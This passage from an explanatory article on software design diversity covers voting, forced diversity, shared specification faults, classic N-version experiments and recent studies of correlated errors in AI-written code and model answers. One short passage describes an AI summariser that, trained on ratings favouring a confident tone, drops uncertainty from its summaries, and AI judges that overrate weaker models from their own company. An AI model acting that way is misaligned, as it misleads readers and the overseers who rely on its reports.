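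3(0.3)² − 2(0.3)³ = 0.216, or 21.6%.

Voting helps here, though much less than it does with rare hardware failures. But reusing the last value may be a common programming habit. If 70% of versions do it, a majority vote among three versions is wrong 78.4% of the time, and adding more versions raises the error rate.

| Number of versions voting | Vote is wrong if 30% misread the specification | Vote is wrong if 70% misread it |
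|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 92.2% |

The calculation assumes that there are only two readings and that teams choose between them independently. With enough versions, the vote almost always selects the more popular reading. The manager could tell whether this helps only by knowing which reading the doctors intended, and then it would be simpler to correct the document.

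A different adjudicator can do better when one output is known to be safe. If the pump stops whenever any version signals it to, three versions deliver a wrong dose only when all three reuse the old weight. That happens 34.3% of the time if 70% of versions make the mistake, and the figure falls as more versions are added. But one faulty version can stop the pump unnecessarily. The rule also doesn't protect the heavier patients, because no version signals the pump to stop.

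Both models classify outputs only as right or wrong, so they leave out the extra protection from comparing outputs when versions give different wrong answers to the same input.

### Forced diversity

Under forced diversity, managers require teams to use different methods, such as different algorithms or microprocessors. In the Littlewood–Miller model, the aim is to give the teams different difficulty functions, so that their versions are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

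Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, observe that the benefits of diversity usually pass from early design decisions to later ones. Different overall designs tend to produce different code, so the versions may not all trigger the same compiler fault. But writing one version in C and another in assembly language gives little protection against a mistake in the high-level specification. They still consider lower-level diversity useful, because developers often have to buy complex microprocessors with known faults that they cannot correct.

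Forcing diversity can also create new similarities. A manager who assigns algorithms has to add detail to the common specification, which gives one person's ideas more influence over every team. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend that managers show some restraint in dictating the design.

It is hard to know in advance whether different methods will lead to different mistakes. Popov and colleagues, at City University London, studied what forced diversity can guarantee if the methods lead to the same mistakes. They considered a system that needs only one of its two versions to be correct and has a limit on how often it may fail. In their worst case, the more reliable version fails only on inputs where the other version also fails. The pair then exceeds the limit if each version would exceed it alone.

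Suppose a version built with method A has a 5% chance of being too unreliable and a version built with method B has a 50% chance, but nobody knows which method is better. If two teams each pick a method by tossing a coin, each version has a 27.5% chance of being too unreliable, and there is a 7.6% chance that both are. Requiring one version from each method reduces the chance that both are too unreliable to 5% × 50% = 2.5%, because every pair then includes a version built with the better method.

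Leaving the teams free to choose becomes safer only if they pick the better method often enough. Writing *q*A and *q*B for the two methods' probabilities of breaching the limit, where A is the better method, Popov and colleagues show that each team must choose A with a probability greater than

1 / (1 + √(*q*A/*q*B)).

In the example this is about 76%. If the teams always chose method A, the risk would fall to 0.25%, a tenth of the risk with forced diversity. So forcing diversity is a good precaution when the manager does not know which method is better, but it can increase the risk when the manager does know.

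The guarantee holds only if the two versions are developed independently and the system needs just one of them to be correct. Popov and colleagues note that when three equally reliable versions decide by majority vote, diversity is sure to reduce the risk of breaching the limit only if each version's own risk is below 50%.

A wrong specification removes the benefit of diversity altogether. If the hospital requires the pump to give the wrong dose on no more than 0.5% of inputs, the mistaken limit in the specification alone makes every version breach this requirement, so both methods and any pair fail it with probability 1. Popov and colleagues make a related point about their independence assumption, which takes a set of high-level requirements as given without assuming they are correct.

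### Shared corrections and shared tests

The models so far assume that nothing during the project affects both versions in an unpredictable way. This is rarely true of real projects. Managers correct the specification, send clarifications to every team and often test all the versions on the same cases. Salako and Strigini call these "common influences" and add them to the model.

Suppose that *E* stands for such an influence, for example the content of a clarification. Once *E* has taken a particular value, the two versions fail independently on each input, but with difficulties that depend on that value. Averaging over the possible values and inputs adds a further term to the Littlewood–Miller formula:

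P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[Cov(θA,E, θB,E | *X*)].

In the last term, θA,E and θB,E are the difficulties once the influence is known, and *X* is the input. For each input, their covariance measures whether the influence tends to help or harm both versions together, and the term averages this covariance over all inputs.

In the missing-weight example, a team working independently wrongly reuses the old weight with probability 30%, so two teams both do so 9% of the time. Suppose instead that the project's coordinators send both teams the same answer, which the teams always follow and which is wrong 30% of the time. Each version is still wrong 30% of the time, but whenever one is wrong, so is the other. The probability of joint failure on this input therefore rises from 9% to 30%.

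If the coordinators consult the hospital and are wrong only 5% of the time, the versions still fail together, but the rate of joint failure falls to 5%. With two teams, the shared answer is better than separate guesses as long as it is wrong less than 9% of the time. With a majority vote among three versions, that threshold rises to 21.6%.

For some shared influences, Salako and Strigini show which choice is better without knowing these probabilities. If two teams follow statistically identical processes, their versions will, on average, fail together no more often when each gets its own randomly generated tests than when both get the same tests. A shared set of tests will miss the same faults in both versions. The comparison assumes that the separate tests are generated in the same way and that nothing else about the project changes. It doesn't cover dropping a shared round of tests without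 replacing it, which could make the system worse by leaving more faults in each version.

If the teams follow different processes, separating a shared influence is sure to help only when it never pushes the two versions' difficulties in opposite directions. A change of deadline probably meets this condition, since extra time should help both teams. A shared influence that helps one team where it hinders the other can reduce joint failures. A manager might try to create such an influence by letting the teams choose any algorithms as long as they differ.

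These results concern average failure rates for systems that need only one of two versions to be correct, and they do not show how large the benefit is. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for when teams should talk to each other. Boeing regarded communication between software and system engineers as an important defence against requirement errors, and it decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because the necessary restrictions would have limited that communication. Salako and Strigini object that this treats the choice as all or nothing, when some diversity with some communication may work better than either extreme.

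### What an experiment can miss

To measure how often versions fail together, researchers need an oracle, a source of correct answers to compare with the versions' outputs. It may be another program, a list of expected results or a person. Knight and Leveson compared the 27 student programs in their experiment with a reference program they presumed correct. If an oracle follows the same specification as the versions, it cannot reveal that the specification is wrong.

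Such an oracle accepts the overdoses that the pump's requirements document specifies, as would an acceptance test written from that document. In the earlier example, only coding mistakes count as failures under this oracle, so the difficulty appears to be 0.001 for every patient.

When every input is equally difficult, the variance in difficulty is zero. The researchers would find that one version fails on 0.1% of inputs and that two fail together on 0.0001%, the rate expected if failures were independent. They could conclude that the versions fail independently, even though two versions give the wrong dose together on 1% of inputs, 10,000 times the measured rate. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise without correcting it.

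An ambiguous specification is easier to notice, because the oracle's author has to choose one reading. If many versions use the other reading, they all appear to fail on the same inputs, and researchers who investigate may find the unclear passage. But if the oracle's author misread the passage, the researchers will count versions that share the misreading as correct and the correct versions as failures.

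An oracle, like an acceptance test, could expose the pump's wrong limit if it is based on another source. An AI summariser trained on ratings that favour a confident tone needs a similar check. If the same raters judge the finished system, they will probably give its overconfident summaries high marks. Someone who compares each summary with the original report is more likely to notice the missing uncertainty.

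## Experiments with programs written by people

From the late 1970s, researchers tested design diversity by having several people or teams write the same program and then comparing the results. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known of these experiments. They removed as many ambiguities from their requirements as they could, so their results mostly concern programmers' mistakes. Other researchers used requirements that turned out to contain gaps and unclear passages, so their results are more relevant to specification errors.

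### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Two earlier studies had treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it, so they could not detect a mistake that both versions shared.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checked fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers into a decision. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no values, including the intermediate results. All the students used Pascal but chose their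 own algorithms, and they were told not to discuss the project with each other.

To enter the experiment, a program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Each program got a different set of cases, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a reference program. They counted a failure if any value differed or the program raised an exception.

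Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

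Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these joint failures. The Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem in a smaller study, where unexpected ambiguities caused difficulties, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the requirements. Students emailed any remaining questions, and if one revealed a general flaw in the document, everybody received the answer.

The shared faults also looked like mistakes in mathematics rather than misreadings. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. These comparisons are equivalent in theory, but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Two programs with this second fault failed 231 times and 37 times, and whenever the more reliable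 one failed, the other did too.

The experiment shows that a carefully prepared specification does not make versions fail independently. It cannot show how much worse the joint failures would have been with a poor specification. It would also have missed any fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program, although, as Knight and Leveson point out, such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

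### Different mistakes on the same inputs

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the faults that caused them. In some cases several programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others, as the Eckhardt–Lee model assumes. In other cases the errors appeared different and lay in different parts of the solution, but the programs still failed on the same unusual inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures.

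Unrelated mistakes can produce joint failures through error masking, which Bishop explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995). Suppose a program should raise an alarm if any one of several conditions holds. Version A sometimes wrongly decides that one condition holds, and version B makes the same kind of mistake about a different condition. Either mistake can cause a wrong output only when none of the conditions holds, because otherwise the alarm should sound anyway.

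Let *P*₀ be the probability that the correct output is "no alarm". If the internal mistakes occur independently of each other and of the correct output, with probabilities *a* and *b*, then version A fails with probability *aP*₀, version B with probability *bP*₀, and both together with probability *abP*₀. The ratio of actual joint failures to the number that independence would predict is

*D* = *abP*₀ / (*aP*₀ × *bP*₀) = 1/*P*₀.

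If the correct output is "no alarm" on 1 input in 100, the versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if they failed independently, even though their programmers made unrelated mistakes. Clearer requirements would not remove this effect, because it comes from the function the program has to compute. Bishop notes that the launch program contains many operations of this kind and may be close to a worst case. But masking cannot explain all joint failures, since they also occurred in experiments where little masking was possible.

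### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming properly. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual and considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for safety-critical software. They also thought the task, with its six-page specification, was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis and Lyu conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

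They cited their own experiment at UCLA as evidence. Six two-person teams wrote flight control software in six programming languages from a 64-page specification, under strict rules about communication. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more, including one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed much less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments for which figures existed. The 200 test cases were only a final check on programs that the students had already tested. They also rejected the suggestion that their programmers were too inexperienced, since all the experiments used students. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student who had none.

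Their strongest reply was that the small number of identical faults counted by the UCLA team did not show that failures were independent, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no failure rates for the six programs. A later study of twenty programs for NASA, in which Kelly took part, measured coincident failures and also rejected independence.

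Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed exact algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams little room to differ. The critics wanted a rigorous process and Knight and Leveson wanted freedom of design, and both affect specification errors. A detailed specification leaves fewer gaps for programmers to fill wrongly, but it also contains more instructions, and a mistake in any of them can reach every version.

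Joseph argued that when most versions fail, the system gives a wrong result only if their errors are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. Which definition of failure is appropriate depends on the system. An infusion pump whose versions all disagree can stop and call a nurse, while an aircraft's flight controls have to keep working.

The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson, because the UCLA experiment did not test for it. Knight and Leveson's figures also show that voting reduced failures, and they never claimed it was useless. A single program failed on about 0.07% of inputs and a system of three programs on about 0.004%, roughly seventeen times less often. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in June 2026 with AI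 coding agents as the programmers.

### How specification faults survive testing

Some of the other experiments recorded which faults came from the specification. Researchers at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, Germany, had a reactor shutdown program written three times, in three languages. They found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of these came from the specification. Testing had removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults. In ten cases, two of the three versions shared a fault.

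Bishop found the same tendency in several early experiments. Programmers discovered design and coding faults sooner, so specification faults made up a larger share of the faults that remained. The main problems in the specifications were omissions and ambiguities, which led programmers to make wrong choices that other programmers might also make.

Tests based on the requirements don't catch faults in the requirements themselves. A programmer who misreads a requirement will probably also expect the wrong result when testing, so the program will pass. If the requirements omit a case, the person writing the tests may not think of it either. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who write test data tend to make the same mistakes as programmers. They cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused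 correlated failures.

The NASA study shows that testing can catch specification faults. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes how twenty two-person teams wrote programs to calculate an aircraft's acceleration from a set of sensors, some of which might have failed. The programs first passed 75 acceptance tests. The organisers then added to the requirements all the clarifications and corrections they had sent out during development. New programmers ran over 1,100 further tests and repaired the faults they found.

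These tests revealed several serious problems with the requirements. Fifteen of the twenty programs lacked certain values for sensors that had already failed, partly because the requirements were unclear and partly because the programmers did not know enough about navigation. The requirements were also ambiguous about when to look for a faulty sensor. Seven programs did so if two or three consistency checks failed, and two did so if one, two or three failed. Both readings were wrong, so comparing them would have revealed the ambiguity but not the right answer.

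Many teams also made the same mistake when the instructions were clear. The requirements specified that programs should use only 12 bits of each sensor reading, but eleven programs did this incorrectly or not at all. On some inputs six programs gave the same wrong estimate of acceleration, and on others eight gave the same wrong value for the system's status. The status was either yes or no, so any programs that got it wrong necessarily agreed. Vouk and McAllister attribute these matching answers to combinations of faults rather than to one shared fault.

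The repaired programs then ran on more than 900,000 inputs from simulated flights, which revealed further programming faults but no new specification faults. In this phase, the organisers judged the outputs with a test based on the simulated aircraft's motion instead of the earlier reference program, in which they had already found a fault. The result is therefore good evidence that correcting the specification before the main tests had worked, at least for the simulated conditions.

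*Experiments in Fault Tolerant Software Reliability*, an earlier analysis of the twenty programs, reports 61 distinct faults, only seven of which were similar across versions. Most of these seven were trivial enough for proper testing to catch. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification had caused both.

The value of voting in the NASA study is less certain. Bishop reports that voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate by a factor of only four compared with a single program, but the failure rates that Knight and Leveson give for the same study imply a factor of about thirty. Bishop attributes the modest gain to nearly identical faults in many versions, which arose largely because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem.

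Vouk and McAllister also observed that programmers readily departed from the specification when they thought part of it was illogical or believed they had found a valid generalisation. Diversity could then expose a wrong requirement, because some versions would follow it and others would not. But this works only if the requirement looks wrong to a programmer, and the infusion pump's 200 mg limit probably would not.

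The UCLA experiment and a later one by the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell had fewer problems with their specifications. According to Bishop, only two of the 93 faults the UCLA team eventually found were specification faults common to several versions. One arose because text was illegible, and the other because a team did not act on a correction. The UCLA researchers changed their procedures to prevent both.

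The Iowa and Rockwell researchers used the revised procedures, under which coordinators also checked that every programming team had acted on each correction. The teams asked an average of 11 questions each, compared with 150 in the NASA study, and the researchers found no specification faults after acceptance testing. Seven of the twelve programs had no known faults after the first acceptance test, and eleven had none after the second. Voting among three programs, as they stood after the first test, reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 13.

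These results support the UCLA group's claim that a careful process reduces shared faults. But the improvement came from a clearer document, better communication and more testing, which would also help a single version. The researchers could recognise an omission or a misreading more easily than a rule that their document stated clearly but wrongly. The absence of known specification faults is therefore weaker evidence that the requirements were correct than that they were complete and properly understood.

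### The Project on Diverse Software

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) gives the clearest evidence of how incomplete requirements affect program versions. *PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) reviews this collaboration, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. The teams had experienced programmers and good quality control. When the researchers tested the three programs back-to-back, they found no design faults, only faults caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements.

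Five of these faults occurred in only one version, and two occurred in two versions. This supports diversity, because the teams read unclear passages differently and comparing their programs exposed the problem. During operation, a majority vote could also have corrected the five single faults if the other two versions agreed on the right output.

The two shared faults show a weakness of the same method, because a majority vote could have chosen the wrong output. The tests still found these faults because the third program's output differed and people investigated why. The tests could not have found a misreading that all three teams shared, so there may have been more than the seven known faults. Three teams are also too few to show how often teams in general interpret a specification differently.

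In a follow-up study, researchers modified early versions of the PODS programs to let them switch individual faults on and off. For each pair of faults, they measured *D*, the ratio of actual joint failures to the number expected under independence. *D* ranged from far below 1 to far above 1. Most pairs with a high *D* came from known problems in the requirements, and error masking explained some of the others.

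Some pairs of faults in different programs could never cause a joint failure, because one fault always produced a 1 where the answer should have been 0 and the other always produced a 0 where it should have been 1. This is a real example of the negative covariance that the Littlewood–Miller model allows, but it arose by accident, and nobody could have relied on it in advance.

### Testing the effect of a wrong requirement

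These experiments could count only the specification faults that somebody noticed. Jeffrey Voas and his colleagues instead introduced artificial faults to find out which parts of a specification would do the most damage if they were wrong. *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures* (Voas, Ghosh and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's cooling system whose specification has the wrong switch-on temperature. That error would make three differently built versions all fail, just as the wrong dose limit does in the infusion pump.

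Voas and Kassab, in *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity* (1997), describe a procedure for imitating such an error in finished programs:

1. Run all the versions on a test input and record the voter's decision.
2. Choose one instruction in the specification and find the code that implements it in each version.
3. In one version, picked at random, change the value that this code calculates by a random amount.
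4. Change the corresponding value in every other version by the same amount.
5. Let the versions finish, and check whether the voter's decision has changed.
6. Repeat this with other inputs and other instructions.

If the change is −30, for example, a version that calculated an altitude of 40 continues with 10, and one that calculated 500 continues with 470. This imitates an error shared by all the versions while keeping the existing differences between them. To imitate an ambiguity, the engineers change the value in only some versions, as if their teams had read the instruction differently from the rest.

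Voas and Kassab tried the procedure for a common error on five student programs that controlled the traffic lights at a junction. They altered eleven instructions in turn for each of 510 inputs, which gave 5,610 test cases. They used only the 69% of cases in which a majority of the unaltered programs had agreed on an output. The artificial error changed the voter's decision in 23% of these. The instruction for the eastbound red light was the most sensitive and accounted for 164 changed decisions, apparently because cars arriving from different directions at once had confused several teams, though the tests also used this instruction more often than others.

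Diversity may not be what protected the system in the other 77% of cases. The altered value may have had no effect on the lights for that input, in which case a single program would have done just as well. Voas and Kassab did not report the same test on single programs, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. They used the traffic controller, which they described as a toy example, after failing to obtain a real safety-critical system.

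The method is more useful for deciding which requirements people should check. For the infusion pump, it would show that changing the dose limit alters the dose for heavy patients in every version, so the engineers would know to confirm the limit with the doctors. It would not reveal that 200 mg was wrong. It also would not help much with the missing rule for a patient whose weight is unknown. An omitted instruction has no corresponding code to alter, and Voas and Kassab acknowledge that they cannot easily simulate an incomplete specification.

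## Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Most experiments with human programmers were small because it was expensive to have the same program written many times. AI models now write programs cheaply, and there are enough models for researchers to compare dozens on one task. The results are evidence about the first premise of the argument for diversity, that separately built systems make mistakes on different inputs.

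### The Knight–Leveson experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write Knight and Leveson's missile-launch program. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code. The study used five agent products running 23 language models between them. Each model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, which made 69 configurations.

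Every agent received the original requirements document word for word, 15 example inputs with their correct outputs, and the prescribed function for comparing numbers. The prompt did not suggest an algorithm. The 200 acceptance tests, the million random inputs and the definition of failure followed the 1986 experiment.

Forty-eight programs passed the tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. The 48 programs were mostly very reliable, and 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, 29 standard deviations more than the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

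Changing the programming language did little to prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs from different agent products, both programs failed at least once in 158, and in 87 of those they failed on exactly the same inputs.

### How much one bad program affects the result

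Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. On average, a single program failed 387.44 times and a group of three failed 130.99 times. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, about 56% of all the failures of the 48 programs put together. The other programs rarely share its failures, so almost any two of them will outvote it. The published figures are detailed enough to repeat the calculation without it:

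| | All 48 programs | Without the worst program |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one program | 387 | about 173 |
| Average failures of a group of three | 131 | about 123 |
| Reduction from voting | 66% | about 29% |
| Shared failures expected under independence | 115 | about 31 |

More testing would probably have removed this program without any voting. A program that fails on about 1% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing 1,000.

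Voting helped much less with the mistake that many programs shared. Judging from the figures, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the difficulty of those inputs is 18/48, or 37.5%, and a majority vote of three programs failed on them about 31% of the time. Voting helped only because fewer than half of the programs had the fault.

The choice of agent made a larger difference. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so the vote could not have improved on any of them. This is weak evidence that Codex is better in general, because the experiment used only one task and one program per configuration.

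### A common mistake and an ambiguous requirement

The shared failures came mainly from a mistake in geometry. Condition 9 of the program holds if three chosen points cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius, and condition 14 combines two tests of this kind. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a faulty program reports that the points do not fit when they do.

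The Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, and two or more of them failed together on 419 inputs. These two conditions therefore account for at least 419 of the 429 shared failures. The requirement is clear, so these programs failed to follow a sound specification.

Ron and colleagues found a real ambiguity only in conditions 3 and 10, which concern the angle that three points form. The document does not specify whether to measure the inner angle, which is at most 180 degrees, or an angle that can go up to 360 degrees. In exact arithmetic, both choices lead to the same decision. But the program compares numbers with limited precision, so the two choices can give different decisions very close to the threshold. The reference program used the inner angle, while the faulty programs from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other one, so they were counted as wrong even though the document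 allowed their reading.

At most ten shared failures remain to be explained by this ambiguity and all other faults combined. Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the shared faults come from weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis does not support this conclusion for the wrong-circle fault, because a requirement can be hard to implement without being badly written.

The experiment also kept the specification and the reference program fixed, as Ron and colleagues acknowledge, so it could not have exposed a requirement that was clear but wrong. Derek Jones, who compared the 1986 and 2026 results on Shape of Code, writes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing the same mistakes in different programs, but he knows of no published study of its effect.

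### Two hundred programming problems

One task cannot show how AI models behave in general, and programmers have known about this task since the 1980s. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They generated five programs for each combination. They chose the problems from a set of 1,651 after removing those that were too easy or too hard for earlier models, those with short solutions, and six that allowed more than one valid answer.

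They first discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total. They then compared the remaining programs in pairs. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share about

*F*₁*F*₂ / *T*

failures. Two programs that each fail three of ten tests should therefore have 0.9 failures in common. If they fail the same three tests, the overlap is 3 standard deviations above this expectation. The average in the study was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The programs' mistakes were most alike on the unusual inputs where a backup would be most useful.

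To measure what this costs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much of the possible gain a majority vote achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

Reliability here means the share of problems on which a program, or a group of programs that votes, passes every test. Suppose single programs solve 80% of the problems, and a vote solves 84% but would solve 90% if failures were independent. The vote gains 4 percentage points instead of 10, so its effectiveness is 0.4.

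In the experiment, voting among three programs achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, and voting among five achieved 0.44. Average reliability rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the share of the possible gain fell to 0.27 with three programs and 0.24 with five. Using several models therefore helped considerably. Using several languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for something unconventional.

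Pairs of models varied widely around this average. Votes among five programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. At the other extreme, votes combining two small models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, did worse than their average member. This can happen when most versions are wrong about the same input, as in the earlier example where 70% of the infusion pump programs reuse an old weight.

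Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 programs by hand. On one problem, which asked whether matching values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the positions of the values. The test results alone would have made these programs look more diverse than they were.

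Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because their specifications are precise. They regard this as the best case for independence, and argue that if diversity is absent here, it is unlikely to appear in messier work. That is reasonable for programming mistakes, but it does not follow for gaps in a specification, because models could interpret an unclear instruction differently, as the teams in the Project on Diverse Software did. The study cannot show whether models would do this, because it left out problems with unclear specifications.

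### When two models are both wrong

Multiple-choice questions let researchers see which mistake a model makes as well as whether it makes one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

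Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. The comparison therefore uses only questions that both models got wrong. On the first leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

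Shared mistakes affect the adjudicator as well as the versions. Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it judges will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each shortlisted the top quarter of applicants. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random and independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of this agreement was error.

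Part of the agreement may also come from the multiple-choice format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on a single small model. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every ordering of the options, little of this grouping remained, and he traced what did mostly to two pairs of nearly identical models. Ali did not measure how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer, so his result does not refute Kim and colleagues, but it is a reason to check such figures with the options reordered.

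Spiro (2026) reports in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that different models' forecasting errors are highly correlated. He asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models behave almost like a single forecaster.

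That conclusion is too strong, because every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose that half of the events happen and that two models pick their forecasts at random, without regard to each other or to the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each model's forecasts is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86,

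even though the forecasts are unrelated. A simpler result in the study is more convincing. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove an error that they all make in the same direction.

### Voting or the best single model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The most popular answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models had the same individual accuracies but failed independently, a majority would have been right on more than 98% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

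Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question has four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. They therefore overstate the models' collective ability when they infer that the models can collectively answer the questions but that voting fails to find the answers.

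Some of the hardest questions were faulty. Two referred to a government resolution that the models had not been given, one was ambiguous, and one offered an answer that read "thirty percent (10%)". When many models fail such a question, the problem may be the question or its answer key rather than the models.

The three studies that tested voting gave similar results:

| Study | Average single version | Majority vote | Best single version |
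|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | 387 failures per million inputs | 131 failures (three programs) | No failures (27 programs) |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 0.88 reliability | 0.91 (five programs) | 0.98 (GPT-OSS) |
| Manrique and colleagues | 74.6% correct | 84.3% (15 models) | 90.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In each study, voting beat the average version but lost to the best one, partly because errors were correlated and partly because weak versions counted as much as strong ones. Voting is still useful to someone who does not know which version is best. In the law test, it did better than 11 of the 15 models. Finding the best version requires reliable answers to check each version against. If the answers used come from a faulty specification, the version that scores best may be the one that follows the fault most closely.

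### Why models make the same mistakes

Researchers have proposed several causes. They matter to anyone who is choosing models for a diverse system, because each suggests a different remedy.

Companies train their models largely on text from the same public internet, so a false belief that is common online can reach all of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four families of models from different companies made similar errors about writing systems. It attributes the errors to this shared source of text, on the grounds that the models have almost nothing else in common. However, such models usually also share a basic architecture and similar methods of training on human feedback.

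Spiro also found that, across five topics, the models' forecasts were too high or too low in nearly the same pattern as human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned human biases from human writing, but a correlation based on five topics could easily be chance.

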